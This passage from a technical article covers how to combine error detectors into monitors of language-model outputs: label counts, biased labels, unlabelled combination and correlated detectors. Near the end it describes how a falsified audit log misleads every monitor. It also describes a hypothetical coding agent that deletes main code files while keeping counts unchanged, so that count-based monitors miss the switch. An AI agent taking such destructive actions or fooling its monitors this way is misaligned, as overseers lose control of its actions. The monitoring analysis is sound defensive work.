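L₀ is the average log loss of a model that assigns every output the base rate, and L₁ is the average log loss of the meta-model. At a base rate of 2%, L₀ is 0.098. Even a perfect model, with L₁ = 0, would therefore have an R² of only 0.178. When developers have no earlier results to go by, a common convention is to assume 15% of this maximum, which is 0.0267. With p = 5 and S = 0.9, the formula then gives

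n = 5 / (−0.1 × ln(1 − 0.0267/0.9)) ≈ 1,660

About 33 of these outputs would be errors, or between six and seven per weight. A stricter target of S = 0.95 would require about 3,500 outputs.

The result depends heavily on the assumed R². The table below converts R² to AUROC, assuming that the combined score has a bell-shaped distribution with the same spread for errors as for correct outputs. The values are for five detectors, a base rate of 2% and S = 0.9.

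| Expected AUROC | R² | Labelled outputs | Errors | Errors per weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.0107 | 4,200 | 84 | 17 |
| 0.80 | 0.0267 | 1,660 | 33 | 7 |
| 0.90 | 0.0583 | 750 | 15 | 3 |

Weak detectors need more data because their signal is harder to tell from noise. The number of events needed per weight also varied widely in Riley and colleagues' two medical examples, from 4.8 for a diagnostic model of Chagas disease to 23 for a model of recurrent blood clots.

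The last row of the table is too optimistic, and 15 errors are probably too few for a team with five good detectors. In *Separation-like irregularity and sample size optimism in high-discrimination logistic prediction models*, Liang, Wang and colleagues (2026) simulated models with ten inputs and base rates of 5% to 20%. They searched for the smallest sample at which the shrinkage factor averaged at least 0.9 and fell below 0.8 in no more than a fifth of repeated samples. The formula's sample size was close to this minimum at moderate AUROC but far too small at 0.90. Strong detectors nearly separate the errors from the correct outputs, so small samples often produce extreme risk scores. Liang and colleagues recommend running a simulation as well as using the formula when developers expect a high AUROC.

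The developers also need to estimate the base rate, because it determines the intercept. Riley and colleagues generally recommend a margin of error of at most five percentage points, which is too wide to be useful at a base rate of 2%. Estimating the base rate to within half a point takes about 3,000 randomly sampled outputs, more than the formula requires for the weights.

All these numbers are for logistic regression. According to Riley and colleagues, flexible methods such as random forests and neural networks can need more than ten times as many events per input, and can remain unstable even with more than 200 events per input. If the meta-model takes five detectors as inputs, 200 events per input means 1,000 labelled errors. Finding that many by random sampling would require labelling about 50,000 outputs if 2% of outputs contain errors.

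### Data for thresholds and tests

Testing a monitor can take more labelled errors than training it. To estimate a rate q to within a margin h, with 95% confidence, a team needs about

n = 1.96² · q(1 − q) / h²

labelled examples of the relevant kind. For a false alarm rate, these are correct outputs, and for a detection rate, they are errors. The next table converts both into random outputs at a base rate of 2%.

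| Purpose | Labels needed | Random outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Fit five weights, ten errors each | 50 errors | 2,500 |
| Estimate a 1% false alarm rate to within half a point | 1,520 correct outputs | 1,550 |
| Estimate an 80% detection rate to within five points | 250 errors | 12,500 |

If the team tests on only 50 errors and measures a detection rate of 80%, the margin of error is 11 points, so the true rate could be anywhere from 69% to 91%. Estimating a false alarm rate of 0.1% to within half its value takes about 15,000 correct outputs. Even if a monitor raises no false alarms on 300 correct outputs, its true false alarm rate could still be 1%.

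Developers need correct outputs to set the threshold, in addition to those for the test. If they set the threshold so that 1% of 1,520 correct outputs score above it, the actual false alarm rate will usually be between 0.5% and 1.5%.

Showing that the stack beats its best detector takes even more errors. Suppose both have the same false alarm rate and the team tests them on the same 250 errors. The stack catches 20 that the detector misses, and the detector catches 10 that the stack misses. The stack's detection rate is then four points higher, but the margin of error on the difference is 4.3 points, so the result is compatible with no gain.

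Riley, Snell and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)*, warn that many studies testing medical models on new data are too small to give reliable answers. For developing a model on a small dataset, Riley and colleagues recommend fitting it to all the data and estimating overfitting by resampling, rather than holding some data out. This advice suits a team with 60 labelled errors, as long as the team repeats every selection step in each resample. The team will still need new labels later to confirm the false alarm rate in use.

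### Oversampling errors

Some teams have a cheap source of additional errors, such as answers that users reported or code that failed its tests. Adding them gives the meta-model more errors to learn from but makes errors look too common. The previous section corrected for this by changing only the intercept. Bayes' rule shows why this is enough:

odds of an error given the scores = (share of errors / share of correct outputs) × (probability of the scores among errors / probability of the scores among correct outputs)

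If the added errors are a random sample of all errors, they change the first factor but not the second, and the weights depend only on the second. Van Smeden and colleagues rely on the same property in their simulations, where they fix the number of events in advance.

King and Zeng described the correction for rare events in 2001. If y is the share of errors in the training rows and t is the base rate in use, developers subtract

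ln[(y / (1 − y)) × ((1 − t) / t)]

from the intercept. With 50 errors, 200 correct outputs and a base rate of 2%, they subtract 2.51. An output that the uncorrected model gives a risk of 0.50 then has a risk of 0.08.

These 250 labels are nearly as useful for estimating the weights as 2,500 random ones. The formula gives m = 40 for 50 errors and 200 correct outputs, and m = 49 for 50 errors and 2,450 correct outputs. However, this reduces labelling only if the team can find the errors without first labelling thousands of outputs. Copying the same 50 errors ten times adds no information, although the software will report smaller standard errors.

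Reported errors are rarely a random sample. Users notice a wrong date more easily than a subtle mistake in legal reasoning, and errors that researchers deliberately provoke may differ from both. Adding such errors then changes the second factor in Bayes' rule as well, and adjusting the intercept doesn't correct the weights.

Another shortcut is to label mostly outputs with high detector scores, since these contain more errors. This distorts the measured detection rate. If reviewers label only the outputs that C flags, C appears to detect 100% of errors because nobody labelled the ones it missed. A team can avoid this by also labelling a random sample of the other outputs and giving them more weight. If it labels every output in the top 5% of scores and one in twenty of the rest, it counts each labelled output from the rest 20 times. The estimate of missed errors is then based on few examples,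 so its margin of error is wide.

### Related outputs and biased labels

The sample-size formulas assume that every labelled output is independent of the others, which answers to the same question are not. If each question has k answers and the correlation between their labels is ρ, then for estimating an error rate, n answers are worth only

n / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With ten answers to each of 100 questions and ρ = 0.5, the 1,000 labels are worth about 180. The same applies to answers that draw on one faulty document, or to a hundred failures from one broken software tool. Labelling one answer to each of 1,000 different questions is a better use of the reviewers' time. If a team can't avoid groups, it should resample whole groups when it calculates margins of error.

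Mistakes in the labels are harder to correct, especially when they resemble a detector's mistakes. Suppose a team uses a language model to label 1,000 answers, 100 of which are actually wrong. Judge C catches 70 of the errors and raises 45 false alarms. The labelling model is closely related to C, so it repeats 20 of C's 30 misses and 20 of its 45 false alarms. It labels everything else correctly.

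According to these labels, C detects 90 of 100 errors and raises only 25 false alarms. Detector A catches 60% of the actual errors and flags 5% of the correct answers, and its mistakes are unrelated to those of the labelling model. Measured against these labels, however, A's detection rate drops to 49%. The meta-model therefore gives C too much weight and A too little, and more labels from the same source don't help. A held-out test doesn't reveal the problem either, because its labels contain the same mistakes.

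Reference answers reduce this risk because the labelling model then only has to compare two texts. Without them, the team needs people, or at least a model from a different developer, to label a random sample independently. The team can then check whether the disagreements with the original labels favour one detector.

### Two studies with a few hundred labels

*Data-efficient Meta-models for Evaluation of Context-based Questions and Answers in LLMs* (Belikova, Polev and colleagues, 2025) reports how detection improves as labels are added. The task is to find claims in a language model's answers that the documents supplied to it don't support. The meta-models take internal signals of a language model as inputs instead of the scores of finished detectors, so they are closer to probes than to a stack.

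The features came from three open models with seven to nine billion parameters as they read the answers. One set came from the internal states of a middle layer. The other consisted of lookback ratios, which compare the model's attention to the supplied documents with its attention to the newly written text. In most configurations, the researchers compressed each feature type to 30 numbers. They then trained a logistic regression or boosted trees (CatBoost), or used TabPFN, a neural network pretrained for small tables. TabPFN takes the labelled rows as input and predicts labels for new rows without further fitting.

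The researchers used 50 to 1,000 labelled answers, held out a fifth of them for validation, and repeated each experiment three times. The AUROC rose with the number of labels as follows.

| Labelled answers | EManual | ExpertQA | RAGTruth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.52 | 0.69 | 0.66 |
| 100 | 0.56 | 0.73 | 0.66 |
| 250 | 0.59 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| 500 | 0.61 | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| 1,000 | 0.64 | 0.80 | – |

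Belikova and colleagues describe a sharp improvement up to 250 labels, followed by a plateau. That description fits the ExpertQA results well, but on EManual, a set of questions about product manuals, the AUROC rose about as much from 250 to 1,000 labels as from 50 to 250.

Averaged over the three datasets, logistic regression scored 0.773, nearly as high as the much more complex TabPFN at 0.783, and boosted trees scored 0.765. The best combination of features and classifier beat a plain GPT-4o judge on all three datasets; the judge scored 0.62 on EManual, 0.74 on ExpertQA and 0.70 on RAGTruth. RAGAS, a more elaborate judging procedure that also uses GPT-4o, scored 0.82, 0.82 and 0.84. The best combination matched RAGAS on ExpertQA, came close on RAGTruth with 0.80, and was far behind on EManual with 0.70.

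GPT-4 labelled EManual and ExpertQA, while domain experts labelled RAGTruth. GPT-4's labels could favour a judge based on GPT-4o, but the results show no consistent advantage. RAGAS had its largest lead on one of the two datasets labelled by GPT-4 and no lead on the other.

With 250 labels, 200 remained for training. At most 100 of these can belong to the rarer class, so even a model with only 30 inputs had at most about three events per input. It could still rank answers usefully. The sample-size formulas are about accurate weights and risk scores, while the study measured only ranking, so the two don't conflict. The label counts also don't apply to a system with rare errors, because at a base rate of 2%, 250 random answers contain about five errors.

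*Halu-NLP at SemEval-2024 Task 6* (Mehta, Hoblitzell and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier example, MetaCheckGPT, built for a hallucination-detection competition. The competition had two tracks, one of which revealed the model that had written each text. Each track came with 30,000 unlabelled training examples and about 500 labelled development examples, divided among translation, paraphrasing and writing definitions. The team's main detectors were ChatGPT, a commercial detector from Vectara, and SelfCheckGPT, which measures agreement among repeated outputs. Each was 60% to 70% accurate in initial tests. Meta-models that combined them, such as random forests, reached 84.7% and 80.6% on the two test sets of 1,500 examples, placing the team first in one track and second in the other.

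Errors were common in this task. In a sample of 101 examples for which Mehta and colleagues report counts, the rarer class made up at least 40%. If that share holds for all 500 labelled examples, they contained at least 200 of each class. If only 2% of the outputs a monitor checks were errors, collecting 200 errors would take about 10,000 random outputs. The size of the improvement over the single detectors is also uncertain, because the 60% to 70% figure came from initial tests, not the competition's test sets.

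### Combining detectors without labels

When labels are too expensive, agreement among the detectors can partly replace them. The classic method is the Dawid-Skene model of 1979, which estimates the error rates of several observers when nobody knows the true answers. Applied to detectors that either flag an output or don't, it works in a loop:

1. Take the majority vote as a first guess at which outputs are errors.
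2. Use this guess to estimate the base rate and each detector's detection and false alarm rates.
3. Use these rates to calculate the probability that each output is an error.
4. Re-estimate the rates with these probabilities in place of the guess, and repeat until the numbers stop changing.

The third step uses Bayes' rule. Suppose that the current estimates are a base rate of 10%, detection rates of 60% for A and B and 80% for C, and false alarm rates of 10%, 10% and 5%. If A and C flag an output and B doesn't, the odds of an error are

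(0.1/0.9) × (0.6/0.1) × (0.4/0.9) × (0.8/0.05) = 4.7

The output has a 0.83 probability of being an error, so it counts as 0.83 of an error in the next round. If only C flags an output, the probability is 0.26.

The loop can work because detectors with independent mistakes agree beyond chance only when they follow the truth. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *StackingNet*, give the exact relation for detectors that vote +1 for an error and −1 for a correct output. If the detectors are independent given the truth, the covariance between the votes of detectors j and k is

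q(j,k) = (2π(j) − 1)(2π(k) − 1)(1 − b²)

Here π is a detector's balanced accuracy, the average of its detection rate and the share of correct outputs it leaves unflagged. The imbalance b is the share of outputs that are errors minus the share that are correct.

Three detectors give three covariances, which is enough to find all three accuracies if b is known. Suppose that half of the outputs are errors, so b = 0, and that the covariances are 0.24 for A and B, 0.48 for A and C, and 0.32 for B and C. For detector A,

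(2π(A) − 1)² = q(A,B) · q(A,C) / q(B,C) = 0.24 × 0.48 / 0.32 = 0.36

so 2π(A) − 1 is 0.6 and A's balanced accuracy is 0.8. The same calculation gives 0.7 for B and 0.9 for C. The covariances would be the same if every detector were wrong exactly as often as it is now right, so the method also has to assume that most detectors are better than chance.

### When agreement misleads

In the running example, A and B both depend on the answering model and miss the same confident mistakes. Suppose they are both wrong on 12% of outputs instead of the 6% that independence implies, while their individual accuracies stay the same. The covariance between them rises from 0.24 to 0.48, and the formula now gives a balanced accuracy of 0.92 for A and 0.78 for both B and C. C is the best detector, but it appears much worse than A because it disagrees with two detectors that share mistakes. Adding more unlabelled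 outputs reduces the random error in these estimates but not the bias.

Rare errors make this worse, because even a few more shared false alarms than independence predicts can add more covariance than the detectors' accuracy does. At a base rate of 2%, 1 − b² is only 0.078, so the covariance due to the accuracy of A and B shrinks from 0.24 to 0.019. Suppose each has the same accuracy on errors as on correct outputs. If they are independent, they raise a false alarm together on 6% of correct outputs. If they instead do so on 7%, the extra percentage point adds 0.039 to the covariance, twice as much as their accuracy contributes.

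Weak supervision applies the same idea to many imperfect labelling rules. In *Detecting Errors through Ensembling Prompts (DEEP)*, Chandler, Surve and Su (2024) wrote a range of prompts that ask a language model for a yes-or-no answer on whether a summary contradicts its source. The five best prompts, run on GPT-4 Turbo, had balanced accuracies between 60% and 73%. The researchers compared 16 ways of combining the answers, including logistic regression, boosted trees, Dawid-Skene and LabelModel, a weak-supervision method that estimates how reliable each rule is. They trained the combiners on labelled summaries from datasets other than the one used for testing. LabelModel performed best most often.

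Going from five to nine prompts brought no consistent improvement. Chandler and colleagues attribute this to the additional prompts, which ran on the weaker GPT-3.5. Shared mistakes are another likely reason, since different prompts to the same model draw on the same knowledge. The researchers also tested five established detectors and found that the best threshold for each varied widely between datasets. Accuracy fell substantially when the threshold came from other data, so some local labels remain useful.

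StackingNet can learn with or without labels. It gives each model a non-negative weight, starting with equal weights. Without labels, it forms a weighted consensus, shifts weight away from models that disagree with the consensus, and repeats. Li and colleagues tested it on the answers of ten language models to questions from eight datasets. Combining these answers is the same mathematical problem as combining the outputs of error detectors. The table shows balanced accuracy in percent.

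| Dataset | Best single model | Majority vote | Dawid-Skene | StackingNet, no labels | StackingNet, 10% labelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 89.2 | 87.3 | 88.0 | 89.2 | 89.8 |
| CivilComments | 65.1 | 64.4 | 65.2 | 65.8 | 65.8 |
| EntityMatching | 95.8 | 92.0 | 90.3 | 95.2 | 96.2 |
| IMDB | 96.3 | 97.2 | 96.9 | 97.0 | 97.1 |
| LegalSupport | 65.3 | 64.6 | 64.8 | 64.9 | 65.1 |
| LSAT | 24.4 | 21.6 | 21.9 | 21.4 | 19.9 |
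| MMLU | 59.5 | 54.6 | 53.9 | 54.4 | 58.8 |
| RAFT | 88.6 | 88.1 | 89.6 | 88.3 | 89.2 |

Without labels, StackingNet clearly beat the best single model on two of the eight datasets and tied on a third. With labels for 10% of the examples, it won on five. These results don't support Li and colleagues' claim that combining models consistently outperforms the best single one. The comparison is somewhat unfair to StackingNet, though, because finding the best single model takes labels that a team short of them doesn't have. On MMLU, a broad exam with four options per question, labels raised StackingNet's accuracy by more than four points. Ordinary logistic regression, trained on the same 10%, did well on most datasets but scored exactly 50% on CivilComments, the same as a model that puts every example in one class.

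Li and colleagues acknowledge that models trained on overlapping data make correlated errors, which limits the benefit of combining them. They expect errors to become more independent as companies train models on private data.

A small labelled sample is the best protection against misleading agreement. In the example where A wrongly appears better than C and half of the outputs are errors, A would be right on about 80 of 100 randomly chosen labelled outputs and C on about 90. If their mistakes are independent, this difference is just enough to establish that C is better. If only 2% of outputs were errors, 100 random outputs would contain about two, so the sample would have to include errors from another source.

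## Why correlated detectors add less

### Joint misses

Suppose two detectors each miss 20% of errors. If their misses are independent, both miss the same error in 4% of cases, because 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. If the misses correlate at 0.5, both miss 12%. For two detectors with the same miss rate m and a correlation of ρ between their misses,

share of errors that both miss = m² + ρ · m(1 − m)

which here is 0.04 + 0.5 × 0.16. A system with only one of these detectors catches 80% of errors. Under the "any" rule, a partner with independent misses raises this to 96%, while a correlated partner raises it to 88%, half the gain.

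The correlation between two detectors' misses differs from the correlation between their scores. Suppose each detector misses 20% of errors, and their scores on errors are normally distributed with a correlation of 0.5. Together they miss about 9% of errors. If their misses correlated at 0.5, they would together miss 12%, which requires a score correlation of about 0.75. The rest of this section uses the correlation between scores.

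Even weak correlations can lower the detection rate when many detectors are combined. *Prospects for developing an accurate diagnostic biomarker panel for low prevalence cancers* models a test for pancreatic cancer that combines 40 weak markers. Each marker detects 32% of cancers and raises a false alarm in 5% of healthy people. The test flags a patient when the number of markers above their thresholds reaches a cutoff, chosen to keep the test's false alarm rate at 1%. With uncorrelated markers, the cutoff is seven and the test detects at least 99% of cancers. At an average correlation of 0.05 it detects 94%, and at 0.15 it detects 84%.

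### The effective number of detectors

Averaging several scores helps because their noise partly cancels. Suppose that k detectors are equally good, that the noise in each score has variance σ², and that the noise in any two scores correlates at r. This r is the error correlation. The variance of the sum of the scores contains k variances of σ² and k(k − 1) covariances of rσ². Dividing by k² gives

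variance of the average = σ² · (r + (1 − r)/k)

With independent detectors, the variance would be σ²/k. The effective number of detectors is the number of independent ones whose average would be equally noisy:

effective number = k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

Ten detectors with an error correlation of 0.5 are equivalent to 10/5.5, or about 1.8, independent ones. As the number of detectors k grows, the effective number approaches 1/r, where r is the error correlation. The limit is therefore two independent detectors at a correlation of 0.5 and five at 0.2.

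The idea comes from decision analysis. In *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, Clemen and Winkler (1985) studied decision makers who consult several sources, such as experts or forecasting models, whose errors are correlated. They showed that a set of dependent sources is equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones, and called the upper bounds on the set's precision "remarkably low".

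The formula also explains a common result in ablation studies, in which researchers remove one part of a system at a time. *Beyond a Single Signal* (Ray, 2026) combined eight signals from neural networks to detect unusual inputs. Removing any single component reduced performance only slightly, but combining several signals was essential. Overlapping detectors would produce this pattern. If ten detectors have a correlation of 0.5, removing one reduces the effective number from 1.82 to 1.80, while removing nine reduces it to 1. So even when removing any one detector causes little loss, a team can't necessarily remove them all.

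### A model with learned weights

The effective number applies to detectors that are equally good and equally weighted. A meta-model can give each detector its own weight, which requires a more general calculation. The standard model assumes that the detectors' scores follow one normal distribution for errors and another for correct outputs, with different means but the same variances and correlations.

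A detector's separation is its mean score among errors minus its mean score among correct outputs, divided by the standard deviation within either class. Let d be the list of separations, one per detector. With scores in these units, the within-class covariance matrix has ones on its diagonal and the error correlations everywhere else. Let S be the inverse of this matrix. The best weighted sum of the scores then has a separation D given by

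D² = d′Sd

where d′ is d written as a row. The best weights are the entries of Sd. Statisticians call D the Mahalanobis distance between the two classes. Multiplying by S prevents double counting, because it gives less weight to detectors that largely repeat one another. *How Many Forecasters Do You Really Have?*, a 1991 note, uses the same distance to explain Clemen and Winkler's result.

In this model, the log-odds of an error are exactly a weighted sum of the scores plus a constant, and the weights are again Sd. Logistic regression without a penalty therefore approaches the best weights as the number of labelled outputs grows. With few labels its weights can be far off, so a team with only 50 errors should expect less than D, which is the most that a linear meta-model can achieve.

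For two detectors with separations d₁ and d₂ and error correlation r, the formula becomes

D² = (d₁² + d₂² − 2r·d₁d₂) / (1 − r²)

The AUROC is Φ(D/√2), where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. A detector with a separation of 1 has an AUROC of 0.76. For two such detectors, D² simplifies to 2/(1 + r). At r = 0, D is 1.41 and the AUROC is 0.84. At r = 0.8, D is 1.05 and the AUROC is 0.77, hardly better than one detector alone. The next table extends the calculation to larger groups of detectors with a separation of 1.

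| Error correlation | AUROC of two | AUROC of ten | AUROC of infinitely many |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.84 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| 0.2 | 0.82 | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| 0.5 | 0.79 | 0.83 | 0.84 |
| 0.8 | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.79 |

At a correlation of 0.5, combining infinitely many detectors gives the same AUROC as combining two independent ones. The gap between correlated and independent detectors is larger at the low false alarm rates that monitors need. At a false alarm rate of 1%, one of these detectors catches 9% of errors, ten independent ones catch 80%, and ten with a correlation of 0.5 catch 16%.

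In the running example, suppose that A, B and C each have a separation of 1, that A and B have an error correlation of 0.8 because both depend on the answering model, and that C is independent of both. A and B together reach an AUROC of 0.77, and A and C reach 0.84. All three reach 0.85, so B adds only about 0.01 to A and C. The best weights are 0.56 each for A and B, and 1 for C. Equal weights would reach 0.84.

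Learned weights matter more when one kind of detector dominates. Suppose a team has ten detectors like A and B, all with error correlations of 0.8, and only one like C. An equal average of all eleven reaches 0.80, which is worse than combining only A and C, because the ten similar scores outweigh C's. The best weights reach 0.85. A meta-model can therefore keep redundant detectors from making the combined score worse, but it can't make them add new information.

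Only error correlation counts as redundancy in this model. Guyon and Elisseeff (2003), in *An Introduction to Variable and Feature Selection*, illustrate this with two variables that are independent within each class, each with a separation of 2. If the classes are equally common, the overall correlation between the variables is 0.5. Combining them still increases the separation by a factor of √2, which raises the AUROC from 0.92 to 0.98. Dropping one because of the overall correlation would lose this gain. In a second example, the variables are almost perfectly correlated within each class, and the gain disappears.

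Simulations can seem to show the opposite effect when they fix the predictors' weights in the model instead of their individual strengths. *Impact of correlation of predictors on discrimination of risk models* fixed the weights, and the AUROC in its modelled populations rose from 0.64 to 0.68 as the correlation between two predictors of disease rose from −0.2 to 0.4. If both weights are 1, each predictor has a separation of 1 + r on its own, so a higher correlation makes each predictor stronger. Developers choosing among existing detectors face the reverse situation, because each detector's individual accuracy is already fixed.

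The model assumes that scores are normally distributed, but the judge C has only three possible scores. It also assumes that correlations are the same for errors and correct outputs, but A and B may agree closely on confidently repeated misconceptions and much less on correct answers. When the correlations differ, the log-odds include squares and products of the scores, so a linear meta-model can't use all the information in the scores.

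### When correlation helps

When one detector is weaker than the other, more correlation isn't always worse. If d₁ belongs to the stronger detector, the two-detector formula can be rewritten as

D² = d₁² + (d₂ − r·d₁)² / (1 − r²)

The last term is what the weaker detector adds. It is zero when the correlation r equals d₂/d₁, the ratio of the separations. The weaker detector's separation is then exactly what its correlation with the stronger one would produce, so it adds no information about errors. At higher correlations, the term is positive again.

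For example, if the stronger detector has a separation of 1 and the weaker one 0.5, their AUROCs are 0.76 and 0.64. Their combined AUROC is 0.79 at an error correlation of 0, 0.76 at 0.5, 0.79 at 0.8, and 0.83 at 0.9. At 0.5, the weaker detector adds nothing. Above 0.5, its weight is negative, because the meta-model uses its score mainly to estimate the noise in the stronger detector's score and subtract it.

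In the extreme case, a score with no signal of its own can still improve a detector. Suppose detector A assigns a higher risk to answers with rare names, whether or not the answers are right, and a score N measures only how rare the names are. N has an AUROC of 0.5, but suppose it correlates at 0.8 with the noise in A. The best combination is A − 0.8N. Subtracting 0.8N keeps the difference between the class means at 1 and reduces the standard deviation within each class from 1 to √(1 − 0.8²), or 0.6. The separation rises to 1/0.6, or 1.67, and the AUROC rises from 0.76 to 0.88. This is a larger improvement than A would get from an independent detector of equal quality.

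Guyon and Elisseeff give a similar example, in which a variable with identical distributions in both classes improves the separation when combined with a useful one. Hamilton, in *Correlated Variables Are Not Always Redundant*, constructed a regression in which two variables each have almost no correlation with the outcome but together predict it perfectly. Kontoyiannis and Lucena, in *Mutual Information, Synergy and Some Curious Phenomena for Simple Channels*, found that two correlated observations of a signal are often more valuable than two independent ones at the same noise level. In the normal model, two equally good correlated detectors outperform two independent ones only if their correlation is negative. At r = −0.5, two detectors that each have a separation of 1 reach a combined AUROC of 0.92.

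Gains from a negative weight depend on a stable correlation. Suppose a team fits A − 0.8N when the correlation r is 0.8, and later only the correlation changes. The within-class variance of the combination is 1 + 0.64 − 1.6r. If r falls to 0.5, the AUROC drops from 0.88 to 0.78. At 0.4 it is 0.76, so N no longer helps. At 0 it is 0.71, worse than A alone, because subtracting N now adds noise. Many risk scores also become overconfident, because the log-odds within each class vary about twice as much as they should. An equal average of two detectors with a separation of 1 is never worse than either one, whatever their correlation.

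The negative weight is also hard to estimate when errors are scarce. If the weaker detector has a separation of 0.5 and the error correlation is 0.6, d₂ − r·d₁ is −0.1. With 50 errors and 2,450 correct outputs, the standard error of this difference is about 0.11, so the team can't tell whether the weight should be positive or negative. The non-negativity constraint that Breiman favoured avoids the problem by setting such a detector's weight to zero, but this also loses the whole gain from N. For a monitor, that is often sensible unless the team has a good reason to expect the correlation to persist. A known mechanism, such as the effect of rare names on token probabilities, is a better reason than a correlation found in the training rows.

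Two variables that are useless alone can also separate the classes through an interaction. In another of Guyon and Elisseeff's examples, exactly one of two variables is high in one class, and both are high or both are low in the other, so no weighted sum of the variables separates the classes.

Choosing detectors by their individual accuracy can fail even when their errors are uncorrelated. Cover (1974) constructed two yes-or-no measurements where one is better alone, but two independent copies of the worse one beat two independent copies of the better one. For example, suppose half of the outputs are errors. Detector X misses 20% of errors and flags 20% of correct outputs, so it is wrong on 20% of all outputs. Detector Y misses 45% of errors but never flags a correct output, so it is wrong on 22.5%.

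Two independent copies of X are still wrong on 20% of outputs, because when they disagree, their flags give no information about which one is right. With two copies of Y, any flag proves an error. The pair misses 0.45², or 20%, of errors and is wrong on 10% of outputs. X and Y together are wrong on 14.5%. In the normal model, this reversal can't happen with independent detectors, because their squared separations add up. Detectors with few possible scores, such as judges and tests that return pass or fail, can behave more like X and Y. A team should therefore compare combinations of detectors as well as individual ones.

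### Relevance, redundancy and combination loss

Information theory describes the overlap between detectors without assuming normal distributions. It uses mutual information, the number of bits by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. If half of the outputs are errors, the uncertainty about a label is one bit, and a perfect detector would remove all of it.

Morishita, Morio and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Fano's Inequality in Ensemble Learning*, split the information in a combined decision into three parts:

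information in the decision = relevance − redundancy − combination loss

Relevance is the sum of the information that each model provides about the label on its own. Redundancy is the amount by which this sum overstates what the models provide jointly. It equals the overall dependence among the models' outputs minus the dependence that remains once the label is known. Combination loss is the information in the models' outputs that is lost when the outputs are combined. Earlier researchers used only relevance and redundancy.

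Suppose the two detectors that each miss 20% of errors also each flag 20% of correct outputs, half of the outputs are errors, and the system uses the "any" rule. In the correlated case, the two detectors' misses have a correlation of 0.5, and so do their false alarms. The values are in bits and rounded.

| | Independent | Correlated at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 0.556 | 0.556 |
| Redundancy | 0.096 | 0.213 |
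| Information in the two flags | 0.461 | 0.343 |
| Combination loss | 0.128 | 0.054 |
| Information in the decision | 0.332 | 0.289 |

One detector alone provides 0.278 bits, so the correlated partner adds almost nothing to the decision. Independent detectors are also partly redundant, since both provide information about the same label. Combination loss is smaller in the correlated case because the rule discards information mainly when the two flags disagree, which happens less often.

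Fano's inequality converts the information in a decision into a minimum error rate. For a yes-or-no label with one bit of uncertainty, the error rate p must satisfy

−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) ≥ 1 − information in the decision

With 0.289 bits, p is at least 19.5%. The "any" rule is wrong on 20% of outputs in the correlated case, so the bound is close. The older bound without combination loss is always negative for two classes, so it doesn't rule out any error rate.

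Morishita and colleagues tested their account on eight language-classification tasks with 16 ensembles of 15 models each. They used four methods to create the models and four to combine them (majority vote and three kinds of stacking). Across the ensembles, the improvement in their bound had a correlation of 0.984 with the actual reduction in errors, compared with −0.238 for the older bound.

This is weaker evidence for the theory than it seems. By definition, the three parts always add up to the information that the final decision contains about the label. The researchers calculated this total on the same test sets as the error rates, so the two should be closely related. The older bound gives the same value whether an ensemble uses voting or stacking, so it couldn't have predicted differences between the two methods.

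The breakdown is more useful for explaining why an ensemble does well. In the next table, relevance and redundancy are averages per model, expressed as percentages of the information in the best single model. The last two columns show the reduction relative to that model's error rate, which averaged 15.5%.

| What differs among the models | Relevance | Redundancy | Majority vote | Logistic stacking |
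|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random seed only | 100 | 85 | 9.6% | 10.1% |
| Sample of training examples | 90 | 74 | 7.3% | 8.2% |
| Training settings | 89 | 75 | 6.8% | 8.5% |
| Type of language model | 86 | 70 | 6.5% | 11.9% |

Models that differed only in their random seed were the most accurate and the most redundant. The ensemble with five types of language model had the least accurate members on average but also the least redundancy. It came last under majority vote and first under logistic stacking. The vote counted weak and strong models equally, while the logistic meta-model gave the most accurate type an average weight of 0.49 and the least accurate 0.21. The difference between these two results is far larger than the variation between repeated runs, but several of the smaller differences in the table are not. More complex meta-models did not consistently outperform logistic regression.

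Diverse detectors are therefore most useful when the combining rule can account for their different accuracies. But the three parts are difficult to estimate for a large set of detectors. Fifteen yes-or-no detectors can produce 32,768 patterns of flags, far more than a labelled sample can cover, so Morishita and colleagues had to use an approximation.

### The floor from shared noise

The limit on the effective number of detectors also appears in recent work on monitoring AI agents, systems that take actions as well as producing text. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026), a preliminary monograph by two Federal Reserve researchers, models a group of monitors that take noisy readings of an agent's behaviour at regular intervals. Each monitor's noise has one part that is identical for all monitors and one part that is its own. The monograph proves that averaging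 removes only the individual part. The variance of the average follows the same formula as for k detectors above, so it never falls below rσ².

If four monitors already read the same audit log, a fifth that reads it adds almost nothing, and an attacker who falsifies the log misleads all five.

The floor limits the speed of detection but does not make it impossible, because the monitors keep taking readings. Nagaraj and Lee apply a classical result on detecting a change as quickly as possible. The expected delay, counted in readings, is

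1/2 + ln(1/α) / (D²/2)

where α sets the tolerance for false alarms and D is the combined separation at each reading. With α = 0.001, one monitor with a separation of 1 takes about 14 readings to detect a change. Ten independent monitors take about two. With a noise correlation of 0.5, even infinitely many monitors take about seven. This calculation assumes that the noise is new at each reading. If a falsified log stays falsified, waiting for more readings doesn't help.

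The theorem extends to monitors that measure several aspects of behaviour at once. The floor applies only in directions affected by shared noise. In other directions, information grows in proportion to the number of monitors. Nagaraj and Lee confirmed the formulas in simulations, but they used illustrative values, so the results do not show how much noise real monitors share.

The floor also depends on the shared noise affecting every monitor equally. Suppose all monitors respond equally to misbehaviour, but half pick up twice as much of the shared noise as the rest. Subtracting the average of the more affected group from twice the average of the less affected group then cancels the shared noise, and the floor disappears. The negative weight works as it does in A − 0.8N, and it fails in the same way if the proportions change.

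Adding monitors also doesn't help if none of them measures the violation. Nagaraj and Lee describe a coding agent whose monitors all count destructive operations, such as deletions, but don't record what they affect. If the agent switches from deleting scratch files to deleting the same number of files in the main code, the counts stay the same. More monitors of this kind can't detect the switch, even if they share no noise, but a monitor that records what is deleted can.

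## Variance inflation factors as a check for redundant detectors

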